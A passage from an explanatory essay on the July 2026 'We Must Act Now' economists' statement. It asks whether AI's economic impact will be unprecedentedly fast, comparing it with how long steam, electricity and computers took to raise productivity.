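# Is AI's speed unprecedented? The argument around the economists' "We Must Act Now" statement of July 2026

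## What did the economists say about AI's speed, and who said it?

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and technology executives released "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement on AI and the economy. They wrote that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. The Industrial Revolution, the shift from hand work to machine production, began in Britain in the eighteenth century and led to roughly two centuries of sustained growth.

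In the press release that accompanied the statement, the economist Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, also said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. News reports often printed this alongside the statement's own claim about speed, but it is Korinek's view, and it makes a much stronger claim about timing than the one everyone signed.

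### The three points of the statement

Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reproduced the whole text. In outline, its three numbered points are these:

1. "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years."
2. Such an advance could transform the economy in a way that has no precedent, "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". The possible risks include displacement on a large scale, meaning that workers lose jobs or tasks because a machine now does them. The possible benefits include much higher living standards.
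3. Economists, policymakers and technology leaders "must act now". They need to understand the economics of so powerful a technology, and to build incentives, guardrails and institutions that steer AI towards complementing people. Steering here means deliberately influencing which kinds of AI companies develop.

The signatories committed themselves more firmly to preparation than to any prediction. The statement's first point uses "may" and its second uses "could" twice, so both describe what is possible without giving a probability. An economist who gave a transformation on this scale a one-in-ten chance could honestly sign both. The third point, which calls for preparation, uses "must" and attaches no condition.

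The ten years in the first point refer to what AI will be able to do. The signatories gave no date or duration for the transformation itself. They only compared it with the Industrial Revolution, and they gave no duration for that either. Historians often date the Industrial Revolution from about 1760 to 1840. An AI transformation that took thirty years would last less than half as long. Some signatories might well call that "vastly shorter", while others may have had five years in mind, and the wording allows either.

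"Larger" is just as open, since it could refer to output per person, the number of occupations that change, or something else. Buie-Moltz (2026) weakened the claim in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*, describing change "on the scale of" the Industrial Revolution, whereas the signatories had written of something larger. Axios attributed the broad agreement to the organisers keeping the text tight and vague. The technology newsletter Platformer pointed out in *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* that the statement also contains no specific policy request.

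### Who organised it and who signed

Four economists organised the statement, and the press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), lists their posts. Erik Brynjolfsson is a professor at Stanford University and directs the lab that issued the release. Ajay Agrawal is a professor at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management. Tom Cunningham is a researcher at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that analyses AI's potential risks (Wong, 2026, *Economists, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Bring ‘Large-Scale Job Displacement’*). Korinek is a professor at the University of Virginia, on leave at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models.

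Korinek heads Transformative AI Economic Studies at Anthropic, according to Buie-Moltz, and joined in March 2026, four months before the statement, according to Reuters' *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026). The job gives readers a reason to be cautious, since Anthropic gains when customers and investors expect AI to be powerful. But it does not explain where Korinek's views came from. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, reports that Korinek switched from studying financial crises to studying AI in 2015, long before joining the company. The press release disclosed Korinek's leave, but some of the coverage did not. China Daily's *Tech experts, economists warn of rapid AI disruption* (2026) identified Korinek only as a professor at the University of Virginia.

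The signatories are unusually mixed. Axios noted Paul Krugman on the left, Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, and people who have held senior economic policy posts, such as Jason Furman, Gita Gopinath and Gina Raimondo. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, adds Joseph Stiglitz and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics and had earlier been prominent AI sceptics, also signed. So did the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and Eric Schmidt, Reid Hoffman and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla from business.

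Several signatories work for the companies that build the most advanced AI. Reuters named OpenAI finance chief Sarah Friar, Google DeepMind chief scientist Jeff Dean and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They signed in their own names, and the news site Silicon Canals noted that the companies themselves did not sign. The headline phrase "200 economists" is therefore loose, because some of the 200 are not economists and some of the economists work for AI companies.

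This affects how much weight the list adds to the claim about speed. Economists know how earlier technologies spread and what they did to wages and output. The first point is about how powerful AI will be in 2036, and few economists have special knowledge of that. Many of the people who have it work in the industry, which raises a concern about their independence. The academic researchers, such as Bengio, partly address that concern. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) carried a separate remark in which Bengio called a drastic transformation of economies "highly plausible" on the present course of AI development, without giving a timetable.

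The published counts differ, mostly for minor reasons. Reuters reported 15 Nobel laureates, while the press release gave 16. Reuters published at 7:23 a.m. New York time on the day of the release and may have worked from a list that was one name short. The Associated Press story that ABC News ran at noon has 16. In *Fortune*, *Almost 200 economists warn of AI-driven job displacement* (Nusca, 2026) gave the total as "nearly 200" a day after another article in the magazine had put it at over 200, which looks like careless rounding.

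The larger gap arises because the counts were taken at different times. More than 200 people had signed at launch, the organisers kept the list open, and by 15 July Axios put the total near 2,000. Sixteen laureates made up about 8 percent of the roughly 200 names at launch, but the same sixteen would make up less than 1 percent of 2,000. Descriptions of how eminent the signatories are therefore apply to the launch list, while the later total is better evidence of how widely the appeal spread.

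Signatories endorsed only the statement's four sentences. Mordecai Kurz, an economist at Stanford, signed and then told Guggenheim that the text was too weak. The 200 signatories did not sign the organisers' separate remarks in the press release, and this matters most for Korinek's.

### Korinek's comparison with steam, electricity and computers

"Steam, electricity, and computers each gave societies decades to adapt," Korinek said in the press release, adding that AI "may give us only a few years". Reuters and China Daily quoted the sentence, and the law firm CMS reports that Korinek also posted it on X. The statement itself mentions only one earlier transformation, the Industrial Revolution, and does not include the phrase "a few years".

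All three of Korinek's examples are what economists call general-purpose technologies, meaning that most of the economy uses them, they keep improving and they prompt further inventions. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025), an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, explains the idea by contrasting steam power with a better bread oven. The oven makes bakers more productive but does little for anyone else. Steam power could drive a mill, a pump or a locomotive, and each use required new inventions of its own.

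The internet is a common example that Korinek did not list. Jones groups it with electricity and semiconductors in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. For Jones, AI is in one sense just the latest technology of this kind and should at least continue the transformation of the past century. Jones also sees a case that this time is different, because automating intelligence may have broader effects than electricity or semiconductors had. Korinek's remark extends the difference to how soon the effects come.

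A person can accept the statement and reject Korinek's sentence, and Acemoglu comes close to doing so. In the interview with Guggenheim, he said that the acceleration of AI around the turn of 2026 had surprised him, and that AI would definitely be able to do 10 percent of tasks or jobs within ten years, with huge disruptive effects. But he called it unrealistic to expect AI to do 40 or 50 percent of entry-level work within a couple of years.

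Brynjolfsson, another organiser, said in the press release that AI's capabilities are advancing much faster than economists' understanding of the consequences. This compares the speed of a technology with that of a field of research, so it could be true even if the economy changed slowly. China Daily also reports that Brynjolfsson, like many other economists, expects AI to raise living standards in the long run, as the Industrial Revolution and computing did, but worries that the change will come much faster this time. This is close to Korinek's view, though it doesn't specify a number of years.

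"We are driving in the fog," Cunningham said, adding that the next turn of events is very hard to predict. The press release attributes these words to him, as do Wong and The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, attributed them to Korinek, and the error was easy to pick up because the *Fortune* article used the words in both its headline and its opening. The mistake obscures a difference in emphasis between two organisers. Korinek gave a rough estimate of how long societies may have, while Cunningham stressed how hard it is to foresee anything of the sort and asked for a coordinated effort to find out.

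### Four kinds of pace

Much of the disagreement over whether AI is fast comes from the word "fast", which can refer to at least four things.

Capability progress is how fast AI systems become able to do more, whether or not anyone uses them. Uptake is how fast people and firms start using a technology, and how much they use it. Economic transformation is a large change, caused by this use, in output, productivity, jobs or how firms are organised. Adjustment time is how long workers, firms and governments have to adapt before a technology's effects become large.

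The statement's first point is about capability progress, and its second is about economic transformation. Korinek's sentence is about adjustment time. None of the three covers uptake, although people have to adopt an AI system that can do a job before it does that job in the economy.

An invented example shows how much the four can differ. Suppose that in 2027 a company releases an AI system that prepares business accounts as well as a qualified accountant. Capability progress in accounting has been very quick. Most firms wait until auditors and insurers accept the system's work, and buy it only in 2032, so uptake is slow. For some years they keep their accountants to check the results, so neither costs nor jobs change much, and there is uptake without transformation. Large layoffs begin in 2037, so accountants have had ten years' notice.

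Adjustment time can be short for one occupation even when it is long for the economy as a whole. If auditors instead approve the system within months and firms cut staff in the same year, accountants have almost no time to adjust, but national output may hardly change because accounting is a small part of it.

Economists who are impressed by AI's abilities still disagree about the later stages. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in capabilities is already under way. But they think it extremely unlikely that growth in advanced economies will exceed 10 percent a year within the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, which they still call massive. Steady growth of 4.5 percent doubles an economy in about sixteen years, while growth of 15 percent doubles it in five, leaving far less time to rewrite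 tax law or retrain a workforce.

Korinek's own research allows for a similar spread. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026) presents a model that converts assumptions about AI's capabilities into paths for output, wages and unemployment in the United States up to 2030, and illustrates it with three scenarios. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment, so most people would have trouble noticing by then that a transformation had begun. In the extreme one, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. This is the scenario that resembles a world with "only a few years" to adapt.

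Korinek thinks very fast change is a serious possibility. Cole reports the warning that full automation of AI research could set off an explosion in growth within three years. But the warning is conditional on that full automation, and the remark in the press release is qualified with "may".

When the statement came out, the evidence of rapid change was also clearer for AI's capabilities than for its effect on jobs. Acemoglu, a sceptic about AI's economic effects, accepted that capabilities were accelerating. But the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre that Platformer quoted, had reported in June that the share of workers in each occupation was not yet changing in ways that clearly matched AI's arrival. That finding doesn't refute Korinek, who was talking about what may come. Faster progress in capabilities doesn't confirm the forecast either, because AI has to be adopted before it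 can change the economy.

### The argument in four steps

Korinek followed the historical comparison with a second sentence: societies cannot improvise their strategy and institutions in the middle of the transformation, and "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Set out in full, with one premise that Korinek left implicit, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Societies had decades to adapt to earlier general-purpose technologies.
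2. They may have only a few years to adapt to AI.
3. The institutions they will need take longer than that to build.
4. So preparation has to start before anyone can be certain of the effects.

The first step is a historical claim that we can check against the record of steam, electricity and computers. It says that decades passed between each technology's arrival and its large effects, and that people could use those decades to adapt. These two points are easy to confuse, but a long transition helps a weaver or a typist only if their own trade also changes slowly or someone sees the change coming.

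The second step is a forecast, and of the four it has the least support in existing data. It holds only if AI capabilities keep improving, uptake follows quickly and firms reorganise soon after. A delay at any stage lengthens the adjustment time. Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* said the changes could overturn the economy within years or take decades.

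The third step is implicit, and is partly an observation about how governments have worked in the past and partly a judgement about which institutions the transition will require. A legislature can raise an existing unemployment benefit within weeks, but a new insurance scheme for workers whose wages fall, or a retraining system that employers trust, takes much longer. In the press release, Agrawal supported this step by saying that present institutions developed in a world without accurate machine prediction, and that societies cannot safely rely on them until the transformation is complete. Neither he nor Korinek said how many years the rebuilding would take, so there is no figure to compare with "a few years".

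The fourth step is a judgement about policy. Someone could accept the other three and still reject it, on the ground that policymakers who act early will act in ignorance and do harm. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution made that objection within days, as Axios reported. How strong the objection is depends on the kind of preparation. Brynjolfsson told the *New York Times*, in an interview that Platformer quotes, that better data was among his highest priorities. Collecting data commits a government to very little, and it can't be done afterwards, because a survey that starts in 2030 cannot record what jobs were like in 2026. Trying to steer companies toward building certain kinds of AI commits a government to much more.

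The conclusion in step four follows from steps two and three, so it doesn't depend on the historical comparison in step one. If historians showed that electricity had upended some trades within five years, AI's speed would no longer be unprecedented, but a government that expected the same from AI would have just as much reason to prepare. The comparison explains why societies' habit of waiting for clear evidence, which was workable when transitions took decades, may work badly in a faster one.

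The argument is most vulnerable at step two. If AI also takes decades, governments can respond to its effects as they appear, and acting now is much less urgent. Korinek's sentence uses "may", so a slower transition would not prove it wrong. But readers then have to decide how likely a transition of a few years must be to justify acting early, and neither the statement nor the press release contains a figure.

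## How long did steam, electricity, computers and the internet take to change the economy?

Korinek's argument begins with the claim that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt. Testing that claim requires three dates for each technology: when a workable version appeared, when it came into wide use, and when productivity clearly rose. Productivity can mean output per worker or per hour, but many historical studies instead use total factor productivity (TFP), which is the output a country or industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

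Steam took about eighty years to go from the first of these dates to the last, and electricity took about forty. Computers took between twenty-five and forty-five years, depending on which machine counts as the starting point.

### Steam

Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, mainly useful for pumping water out of mines, and James Watt patented a much more efficient one in 1769. British industry was slow to switch. In 1800 steam engines supplied 35,000 horsepower and water wheels 120,000, and steam did not catch up until 1830, when each supplied 160,000. By 1870 steam had nine times the capacity of water, but mines and cotton mills still used almost half of the steam power, and farms and most services had hardly any. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts gives these figures in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), a study of how much steam added to British growth.

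Crafts measured steam's effect with growth accounting, which divides growth in output per worker among its sources. Steam could add to that growth if each worker had more steam power to use or if steam power became cheaper to produce.

For the first of these, Crafts multiplied the growth of steam horsepower per worker by steam engines' share of national income. Between 1800 and 1830, horsepower per worker rose by 3.9 percent a year, but the engines' share of income was only about 0.4 percent, so the contribution was 3.9 × 0.004, or roughly 0.02 percentage points a year. For the second, Crafts estimated how much the economy saved as steam power became cheaper. He assumed no saving in these three decades because costs in the textile districts had barely changed.

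With railways included from 1830, steam's total contribution looks like this:

| Period | Percentage points added to annual growth in output per worker |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

Steam raised British output per worker by less than 1 percent in total between 1800 and 1830, and by about 8 percent between 1850 and 1870. Most of its effect on productivity therefore came after the period that historians usually call the Industrial Revolution.

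Steam was slow to change the economy partly because the early engines were inefficient. Watt's engine used less than half as much coal as Newcomen's for the same work, but it ran at low pressure, and water power stayed cheaper in many places. High-pressure engines used less than half as much coal as Watt's. Cornish tin mines, where coal was expensive, had them early in the nineteenth century, but they didn't make economic sense in textile mills until a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s.

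Crafts puts the delay after Watt's engine at about eighty years. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), the published version of the study, puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt. The two figures are compatible because the strongest period ran from around 1850 to around 1870.

Growth accounting leaves out indirect benefits, such as the advantages firms gained by clustering in cities once they no longer needed a river for power. Crafts thinks these benefits were larger after 1850 than before, so including them would probably increase steam's estimated contribution without moving it earlier. Growth accounting also does not estimate how Britain would have grown without the steam engine.

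### Electricity

Thomas Edison built generating stations in Manhattan and London in 1881, and within two years electric motors were driving factory machines, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* But around 1900, only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. These figures come from "The Dynamo and the Computer", a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David, quoted in Pethokoukis (2023), *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. David noted that 1900 was about as long after Edison's first power stations as 1990 was after the first microprocessors, so people disappointed in computers might have been judging them too soon.

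Electric motors supplied a quarter of factory power by 1909 (Devine, *From Shafts to Wires*, 1983), just over half in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929 (David and Wright, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, 1999). Productivity growth rose as electric motors spread. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades before the end of the First World War. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and the improvement reached nearly every branch of manufacturing.

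Factory layout explains much of the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to them. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole building.

The first factories to go electric kept this system and just replaced the engine with a large motor. One motor at a Connecticut mill drove 1,200 looms. From the 1890s many manufacturers moved to group drive, in which several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. A firm could then run one department without turning the shafts in the others, and typically burned 20 to 25 percent less coal. But fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so even saving a quarter of it reduced total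 costs by less than 1 percent.

The large gains came with unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Managers could place machines in the order the work passed through them, move one machine without stopping the rest, run cranes where the shafts had been, and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Devine cites an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, who told a meeting in 1901 that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Crocker was summarising reports from manufacturers who had chosen to electrify, so the average factory might have gained less. Even so, these gains mattered more than the savings on coal.

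Engineers knew this by 1901, but most factories waited until the 1920s. The main reason, according to David, was "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Suppose an old steam-powered mill costs $100,000 a year to run. A new electric one would cost $85,000 to run, plus $25,000 a year in interest and wear on the new building and equipment. The owner of the old mill has already paid for it, so keeping it is cheaper by $10,000 a year. Someone starting from nothing has to pay for a building either way and will choose electricity. Electric mills therefore spread only as old mills wear out, or when business is good enough to justify building more. Firms also needed architects and engineers who had designed electric factories before, and at first there were few.

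David and Wright add two causes largely unrelated to factory design. Electricity from utilities became much cheaper in real terms after about 1914, as large power stations replaced the generators that factories had run for themselves. War and then legislation also ended mass immigration from Europe, which made labour scarce. After 1920 industrial workers' hourly wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices in general, than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to use each hour of work better. Electrification therefore only partly explains the surge of the 1920s. The forty-year delay wasn't inherent in the technology, and the surge might have come sooner if power had been cheaper or labour scarcer in 1900.

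### Computers and the internet

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this the Solow paradox. Businesses had been buying computers since the early 1950s, and Intel had been selling microprocessors since the early 1970s. But American productivity growth had slowed. Total factor productivity grew by about 1.4 percent a year from 1929 to 1966 but hardly at all from 1966 to 1989, according to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000).

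One explanation uses the same arithmetic that Crafts applied to steam. David cited the economist Daniel Sichel's estimate that the quantity of computer hardware and software grew by 15 to 17 percent a year between 1987 and 1993. But income from them was only about 1.6 percent of national income, so they could add only about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth. David accepted the arithmetic but didn't think it explained why TFP growth had collapsed.

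David also compared the way firms used personal computers in the 1980s to the way factories had attached a motor to their old shafts. Many firms used the computers as terminals for their existing mainframes, which required only a small fraction of what the new machines could do. Others used them to produce better-looking documents. Few redesigned a whole department's work around them, though David thought the larger gains would come from doing so.

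The gains from computers arrived around 1995. American output per hour grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019). Crafts cites estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel that computers, software and telecommunications equipment accounted for about 1.8 of the 2.4 percentage points of annual growth in 1996–2001. Compounded over those six years, 1.8 points a year comes to about 11 percent, more than steam added in its best twenty years.

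The internet is harder to date. Researchers linked the first computers on its forerunner, the ARPANET, in 1969, and the World Wide Web opened to the public in 1991. The surge came only about four years after the web opened, but it is safer to treat the internet as a late part of the computer's history than as a counterexample to the idea that big technologies need decades. Few firms did much business online in 1995, and much of the early surge came from the industry that made the equipment, as computers and chips rapidly became cheaper and more powerful. The estimates for this period also count computers and telecommunications equipment together, with no separate figure for the internet.

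The surge then ended, and growth in output per hour averaged 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2016, less than half its earlier rate. Productivity growth also slowed in 28 of the 29 other countries for which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had figures. The slowdown started before the financial crisis of 2008, so the crisis can't be the whole explanation. The economist Robert Gordon, whose view Brynjolfsson and his co-authors discuss, considers the decade after 1995 a one-off interruption of a long decline in productivity growth. If Gordon is right, computers needed decades to raise productivity growth and then did so for only about ten years.

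Crafts concluded instead from the comparison with steam that the real puzzle is why people had expected so much more of computing and communications technology. Even in 1974–1990, the years behind Solow's complaint, it was adding about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, while steam never added more than 0.38. The method used to adjust computer prices for quality exaggerates the difference, but by less than 0.2 points. Crafts had already argued in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001) that the technology's contribution was relatively large before 1995.

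### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, one of the statement's four organisers, has a theory of why productivity statistics respond so late. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology have to retrain workers, redesign jobs and write software. This work costs money immediately and creates valuable assets, but national accounts mostly don't count them as output. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) call these assets intangible capital and argue that measured productivity falls below its true level while firms are building them, then grows faster than true productivity once the assets start to raise output. On a graph, the error dips and then rises, like a letter J.

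A hypothetical firm has 100 employees, each of whom produces $100,000 worth of goods a year. Ten of them stop making goods for two years to reorganise the firm around a new technology. In the third year they go back to making goods, and the firm produces more than it did before the reorganisation.

| Year | Goods sold | Reorganisation work, at cost | Total produced | Measured output per employee |
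|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10 million | none | $10 million | $100,000 |
| 1 | $9 million | $1 million | $10 million | $90,000 |
| 2 | $9 million | $1 million | $10 million | $90,000 |
| 3 | $11 million | none | $11 million | $110,000 |

In the first two years, the firm produces as much as ever, but a tenth of its output is a better way of working that it hasn't begun to use. A statistician who counts only the goods therefore concludes that productivity has fallen by 10 percent.

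In year 3 the error reverses, and the statistician overstates productivity growth. Measured output per employee jumps by 22 percent. But the firm now has $2 million of intangible capital, and some of the extra output is a return on that capital, just as it would be if the firm had bought $2 million of machines. If the return and wear come to $400,000 a year, only $600,000 of the $1 million increase in output since before the reorganisation is a gain in efficiency. True productivity has risen by 6 percent over that period, but the statistician, who doesn't know about the intangible capital, reports 10 percent.

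The error depends on how fast firms are adding to their intangible capital. Once they are only maintaining it, they build about as much as they use up, and the statistics become accurate again.

Nobody records intangible capital directly, so *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) estimates it from share prices. If a firm's market value tends to rise by $3 million when it buys $1 million of computers, investors may be valuing about $2 million of training and reorganisation that came with the computers. The paper calculates that American TFP at the end of 2017 would be 15.9 percent above the official level if the intangibles related to computers were counted. On that estimate, official figures were still missing a good part of the computer's effect thirty years after Solow's remark.

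Share prices are an unreliable measure, because investors also pay for monopoly power and sometimes for fashions that fade. The theory is also hard to apply to a technology that is still new. We'd expect productivity to dip if firms were preparing for a large gain, but also if they were wasting money on something that will never pay off, and it's hard to tell which is happening until it's clear whether the gain has arrived.

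The theory implies that part of the historical delay was real and part was measurement error. American factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, but some of the benefit of computers probably existed before 1995 in forms that the statistics missed. Anyone who relies on productivity figures to detect a transformation may therefore notice it late.

### Would AI break a trend or continue one?

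The computer has two possible starting dates in this comparison, because the machines of the 1950s were too expensive for most firms and the microprocessor later made cheap ones possible.

| Technology | Starting point | Wide use | Clear productivity gain | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | level with water power, 1830 | from about 1850 | about 80 years |
| Electricity, US factories | first power stations, 1881 | half of factory power, about 1919 | 1920s | about 40 years |
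| Computers, US | commercial machines, early 1950s | 1990s | from about 1995 | about 45 years |
| Computers, US | microprocessor, early 1970s | 1990s | from about 1995 | about 25 years |
| Internet, US | public web, 1991 | about 2000 | no separate estimate | unknown |

If computers are counted from the microprocessor, the delay before large economic gains fell from eighty years for steam to forty for electricity and twenty-five for computers. If that pattern continues, the delay for AI would be perhaps twelve to fifteen years. Counted from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the gains would arrive between about 2034 and 2038. That would be the fastest transition so far, and in that sense unprecedented, but electricity was also the fastest in its day. Korinek's "only a few years", counted from 2026, would put the gains around 2030, a sharper break with the past.

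I wouldn't put much weight on a trend with three points, though, and it disappears if the computer's history begins in the 1950s. AI's starting point is just as debatable. If we count from 2012, when neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, became much better at recognising images, a delay of twelve to fifteen years would mean the gains should be arriving about now.

Another reason for caution is that computing may have paid off sooner than electricity without spreading any faster. In David's comparison of the two, computers by one measure took 18 years, from 1979 to 1997, to reach a share of business equipment that electric motors had taken 25 years to reach in factories. But only the computer figures take account of improving quality. When David looked only at the motors that drove individual tools and machines, he found that they had spread between 1899 and 1914 at almost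 exactly the rate that computers did later.

Broader evidence comes from research on adoption lags, the years between a technology's invention and when a given country starts using it. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimated an average lag of 47 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The technologies ranged from steamships and railways to mobile phones and the internet, according to a summary reposted by the Foresight Institute. Technologies tend to spread along a similarly shaped curve in every country, so a longer lag means that the curve starts later. Countries have also adopted newer technologies faster than older ones, according to the paper's abstract.

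A later study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, *How do new technologies diffuse*, extended the method to 31 technologies, including newer digital and energy ones, in 139 countries. It put the average lag at 41 years and found that lags have declined.

The averages of 41 and 47 years include many poor countries that got railways or telephones long after the countries that developed them, so they don't show how long Britain or the United States waited for each invention. A country can have a technology that few people use, so *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) also estimates the intensity of adoption, which is how much a country eventually uses a technology once it has it. In the study of 31 technologies, intensity in developing economies was about half that in advanced ones.

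There is good evidence that new technologies reach more countries sooner than they used to, and some evidence that computing raised productivity sooner than steam did. Both trends make a fast AI transition less surprising, but neither points to a delay as short as "a few years". Drawing on the history of computing, Kishtainy similarly concludes that AI may affect productivity sooner than earlier general-purpose technologies did, though not necessarily by as much as in the most optimistic forecasts.

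### Did people use the decades to adapt?

The decades that Korinek refers to did pass, but many of the people affected got little benefit from them.

The best-known case is the English handloom weavers, who wove cotton cloth at home. Spinning machines had made yarn cheap from the 1770s, and many people who had spun by hand lost that work and took up weaving, which was growing. The power loom came about a generation later and could produce as much cloth as 10 to 20 handweavers. Handloom weavers earned an average of 240 pence a week in 1806 and less than 100 by 1820, according to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* These figures are not adjusted for the cost of living, but factory workers' pay stayed at around 120 pence throughout, so the weavers went from earning twice as much as factory workers to earning less.

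A weaver who was 25 in 1806 had seen pay fall by more than half by the age of 39. Yet Crafts estimates that steam was adding only 0.02 percentage points a year to British growth at the time. Power looms and steam engines are different inventions, and inventors had developed the main advances in textile machinery for other sources of power. But an economist with only the national figures would have seen a slow transition while the weavers' trade collapsed.

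Real wages for workers as a whole stagnated in the early Industrial Revolution, even as output per worker rose. Wages began to keep pace with productivity only after the middle of the nineteenth century. Kishtainy attributes this finding to the economic historian Robert Allen. Economists call the period "Engels' Pause", after Friedrich Engels, who wrote about the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe it as lasting half a century, which is long enough to span a person's entire working life.

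Even well-placed observers were slow to see the problem. Weavers' pay had been falling for years when David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the time, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He later changed his mind and added a chapter to the 1821 edition of his main book conceding that machines could harm workers. Parliament acted later still, passing the Factory Act, which limited child labour and sent inspectors into the mills, in 1833 and repealing the Corn Laws, which had kept food expensive, in the 1840s. Most of the damage to the weavers had been done by then.

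Electrification went differently. In the 1920s, the years of fastest change, American factories raised output by 64 percent while the hours worked in them fell by about 5 percent, according to figures that Devine reproduces. But hourly wages had risen sharply, partly because of a labour shortage that David and Wright describe. Computers had more mixed effects. From the 1980s they took over much clerical and production work, and the wages of many Americans without a four-year degree stagnated or fell, Knowable Magazine reports.

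The length of the transition doesn't explain these differences very well. Hand spinners also lost their work to machines, but many could move into weaving. Power looms created few factory jobs for the weavers they displaced. Outcomes depended most on whether displaced workers could find other work and how strong their bargaining position was once they found it. Speed matters because other trades need time to grow and people need time to learn them. If AI spreads faster than the power loom did, and into many occupations at once, moving workers into other jobs could be harder than it was in 1820, when several decades of warning weren't enough.

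## Why might AI change the economy faster than earlier technologies, and what could slow it?

Steam did not transform the economy until boilers improved, and electricity did not until new factories were built. Anyone who expects AI to transform the economy within a few years has to explain why it would not face a similar delay. Korinek gave a broad version of that explanation in a keynote at the Bank of England in June 2026, a month before the statement.

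### Korinek's case

In the keynote *Transformative AI*, Korinek (2026) divided economic history into ages by their bottleneck, which is whatever stays scarce or slow and so limits the economy, however fast the rest of it grows. Before the Industrial Revolution the bottleneck was land. Since then it has been labour, because firms can build more machines but not more workers. That scarcity pushed up wages, and living standards in advanced economies have risen about twentyfold (Korinek, 2024, *The Economics of Transformative AI*).

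Korinek uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that could do every kind of cognitive work that people do. A firm short of accountants could then run more copies of a program instead of waiting for people to qualify. Workers remained scarce after the introduction of steam, electricity and computers. If AI ends that scarcity, those earlier technologies become a poor guide to how long the next transition will take.

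Korinek treats the timing as uncertain and works with scenarios. In research with Donghyun Suh, he compared a future in which automation continues at its usual pace with futures in which transformative AI arrives in 5 or 20 years. The simulations assume these arrival dates and estimate what would follow. In the transformative cases, output grew more than tenfold over two simulated decades while wages collapsed. In an April 2025 talk, reported by the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, Korinek called arrival within two to five years the "fastest, aggressive" scenario and said it came closest to what the leading AI companies were predicting. So "only a few years" is close to the fast end of Korinek's own range, and much of the support for that end comes from the industry.

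The keynote also listed what would keep people in work after machines could replace them: delays in producing and spreading the technology, knowledge that nobody has written down, trust in human workers, and laws. Korinek called these barriers temporary. His critics mostly accept the list but think the barriers could last for decades.

Korinek's keynote gives two reasons to expect rapid change: AI keeps improving as it spreads, and it may help build its own successors. Other writers add that AI reaches users over networks and devices they already have, and that AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, could spare firms much of the reorganisation that electric motors required.

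### AI improves while it spreads

The computing power that developers use to train the most advanced models has been growing more than fourfold a year, according to Korinek's keynote, while better methods make each unit about 2.5 times as effective every year. Together, these gains increase effective computing power tenfold a year. Steam engines improved too, but a mill owner had to buy a new one to benefit. A firm that uses an AI model over the internet can switch to a better one on the day the developer releases it.

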